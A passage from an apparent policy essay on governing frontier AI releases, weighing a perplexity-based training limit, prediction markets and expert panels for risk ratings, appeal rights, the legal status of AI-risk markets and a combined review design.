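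Such a law may not come soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor of public affairs, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation.

### OpenAI's yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a limit that wouldn't require anyone to estimate harm. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends tracking how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of $N$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the measure is

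$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

A better predictor scores lower because it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at scores from 0.68 to 0.70, where a model is about as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

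Developers would have little time to agree. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, models would pass through Pachocki's range in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the old rate.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded by publishing his company's figures and listing the drawbacks of using the measure as a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure covers only the first stage of training and ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example of how much that can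 matter. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored roughly the same on Pachocki's measure, but they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Anthropic worries that a limit on the first stage would push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total uncertainty of 900 units, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800. Their scores, measured as uncertainty per token, would be 0.69 and 0.50. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this particular problem.

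*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how a company could cheat such a limit. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to every Z in the test. Auditors would spot that trick at once but might miss a subtler one. Labs could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance rapidly when it ended. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit as a start, provided a reasonable third party acts as referee, though Pachocki doesn't name one.

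| Proposal | What stops a model | Who judges | What lifts the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abaluck | A forecast probability above a set level | AI forecasters, then human auditors | A lower forecast that lasts for a fixed period |
| Amodei | An "unacceptable risk" | Government, informed by licensed testers | An administrative process still to be defined |
| Pachocki | A limit on perplexity and other measurements | Not specified | A milestone in monitoring AI |

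Perplexity can't replace a danger rating, because it measures the underlying model and doesn't account for filters, access or attackers. A limit on perplexity could delay more dangerous models, but someone would still have to judge each deployment.

### Trigger, prompt, check or monitor

A market price alone would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model may be deployed. Prices are least reliable for rare risks, a rival could push a safe model's price over the limit for a few dozen dollars in a thin market, and the price means something different once traders expect a regulator to act on it. A panel's estimate is safer to use because its members can see private evidence and directly estimate the effect of a delay. But the estimate is still noisy, so an official should be able to depart from it and have to explain why.

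Deciding when to review a model is much easier, since a false alarm takes a few days of experts' time instead of delaying a release. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 100 of them risky, a rating with a typical error of a factor of 5 flags 227 models. If a $1 million review of each could tell the risky ones from the rest, the net gain would rise from $44 billion to $67 billion. Cheap reviews would also let the regulator lower its trigger to 0.1 points, which would raise the number of reviews to 349 but cut the number of risky models missed from 16 to 8. Real reviews also make mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

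A regulator could use a market price to decide when to review a model's deployment if it guarded against brief price spikes, for example by acting on a two-week average. Manipulators could still force unnecessary reviews, and this would be cheap in a small market. The regulator might therefore require a second sign of trouble, such as a similar shift in a forecasting poll, before starting a review.

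Checking a panel's verdict against a market makes sense mainly for questions that resolve quickly. Suppose a panel gives a 10% chance that outside testers will get past a model's filters within 30 days, while the market price implies 45%. The panel may know something that traders don't, or may have trusted the developer too much. It should record its estimate before seeing the price, so that it can't copy the market, and then explain the gap in writing. Within a month, everyone would know whether the testers got through. On a question about mass deaths, a gap would mostly reflect distortions in the market price.

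Markets lose part of their disadvantage after release, because outsiders can then observe how people use the model. Markets can also react at any hour, whereas a panel has to meet. Monitoring is most useful when the developer hosts the model, since Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening but nobody could switch off a model whose weights had been published. Panels would have better information about incidents. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, but traders would see a problem only when somebody made it public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this reporting duty depends on a single definition.

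### Reasons, appeals and secrets

A developer that loses millions of dollars because of a rating will want to challenge it. If a panel put the risk at 3%, the developer can ask what evidence the members relied on, submit new tests and request a second panel. It can't challenge a market price this way, because thousands of traders may have moved it for different reasons and none of them has a duty to explain. A regulator that blocked a release because a contract reached 2.1 cents would have to defend the price itself in court, with very little evidence that such prices are accurate.

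Abaluck's system lies between the two. The forecasters would write explanations, but the regulator would keep them sealed to protect the labs' secrets. A paused lab could reasonably demand to see the explanation about its own models. The public would have to trust the regulator, as it did in June, but this time would at least see the probability and the limit.

The June directive shows how weak the right of appeal can be. US export law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its legal authority. Mayer Brown considers the order unprecedented both in treating an AI model itself as controlled technology and in treating remote access to it as an export. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days by satisfying the department, well before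 most courts could have decided such a case.

Speed and fairness conflict, because an official who has to convene a panel, hear the developer and publish reasons can't stop a dangerous model the same evening. Regulators in other fields usually solve this with a short-term emergency order that expires unless they justify it, and this would suit AI well. A panel following the IDEA protocol could answer a narrow question in two or three weeks if its members had already agreed to serve and signed secrecy agreements.

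### The legal status of the markets

A regulator might not be allowed to use the contracts it would find most informative. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises exchanges such as Kalshi. Federal law lets it prohibit contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Those categories include contracts on an AI-assisted biological attack or criminal hacking, but not contracts on a model's release date or test score.

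Exchanges face other legal threats. By early 2026, several American states were fighting Kalshi in court over whether its sports contracts amount to unlicensed gambling. Sports contracts make up most of Kalshi's trading, so a defeat could shrink the exchange that would host the AI contracts. Belgium and Romania blacklisted Polymarket as an unlicensed gambling site in 2025. If the European Commission relied on Polymarket's prices, it would be using a market that some EU citizens may not legally join.

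Political resistance may matter as much as the law. In July 2003, DARPA cancelled a planned market on events in the Middle East one day after two US senators condemned it as betting on terrorism. A contract that pays out when an AI model helps to kill people would invite the same reaction.

Small research markets are a more realistic option. Since the early 1990s, the CFTC has allowed the University of Iowa to run election markets in which each trader can invest up to $500. A university could ask for similar permission to run markets on filters and laboratory trials. Manifold's play-money markets and Metaculus's forecasting questions avoid most of these rules. Their users have less reason to do expensive research, but a regulator could pay the most accurate forecasters.

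### A combined design

A regulator could use each method for what it does best. Some weeks before a release, the developer would give its test results to a standing panel that it neither chose nor paid. The members would privately estimate the risk of releasing the model now and after each improvement that the developer could make within a month. The organizers could then put the difference in risk directly into the break-even rule.

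At the same time, a research market or a forecasting poll would cover questions that resolve within 30 days, such as whether hired testers will defeat the filters. If the panel and the forecasters disagreed widely, the panel would re-examine its evidence. A named official would make the decision, give the developer the full reasons and publish them with the secrets removed. The developer could appeal to a second panel within a fixed time.

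If the official blocked the model, the order would list what had to change. Commerce ended up with a similar condition in June, when it approved Fable 5 after Anthropic trained a better classifier. If the department had published that condition on the first day, other developers could have tested their own filters against it.
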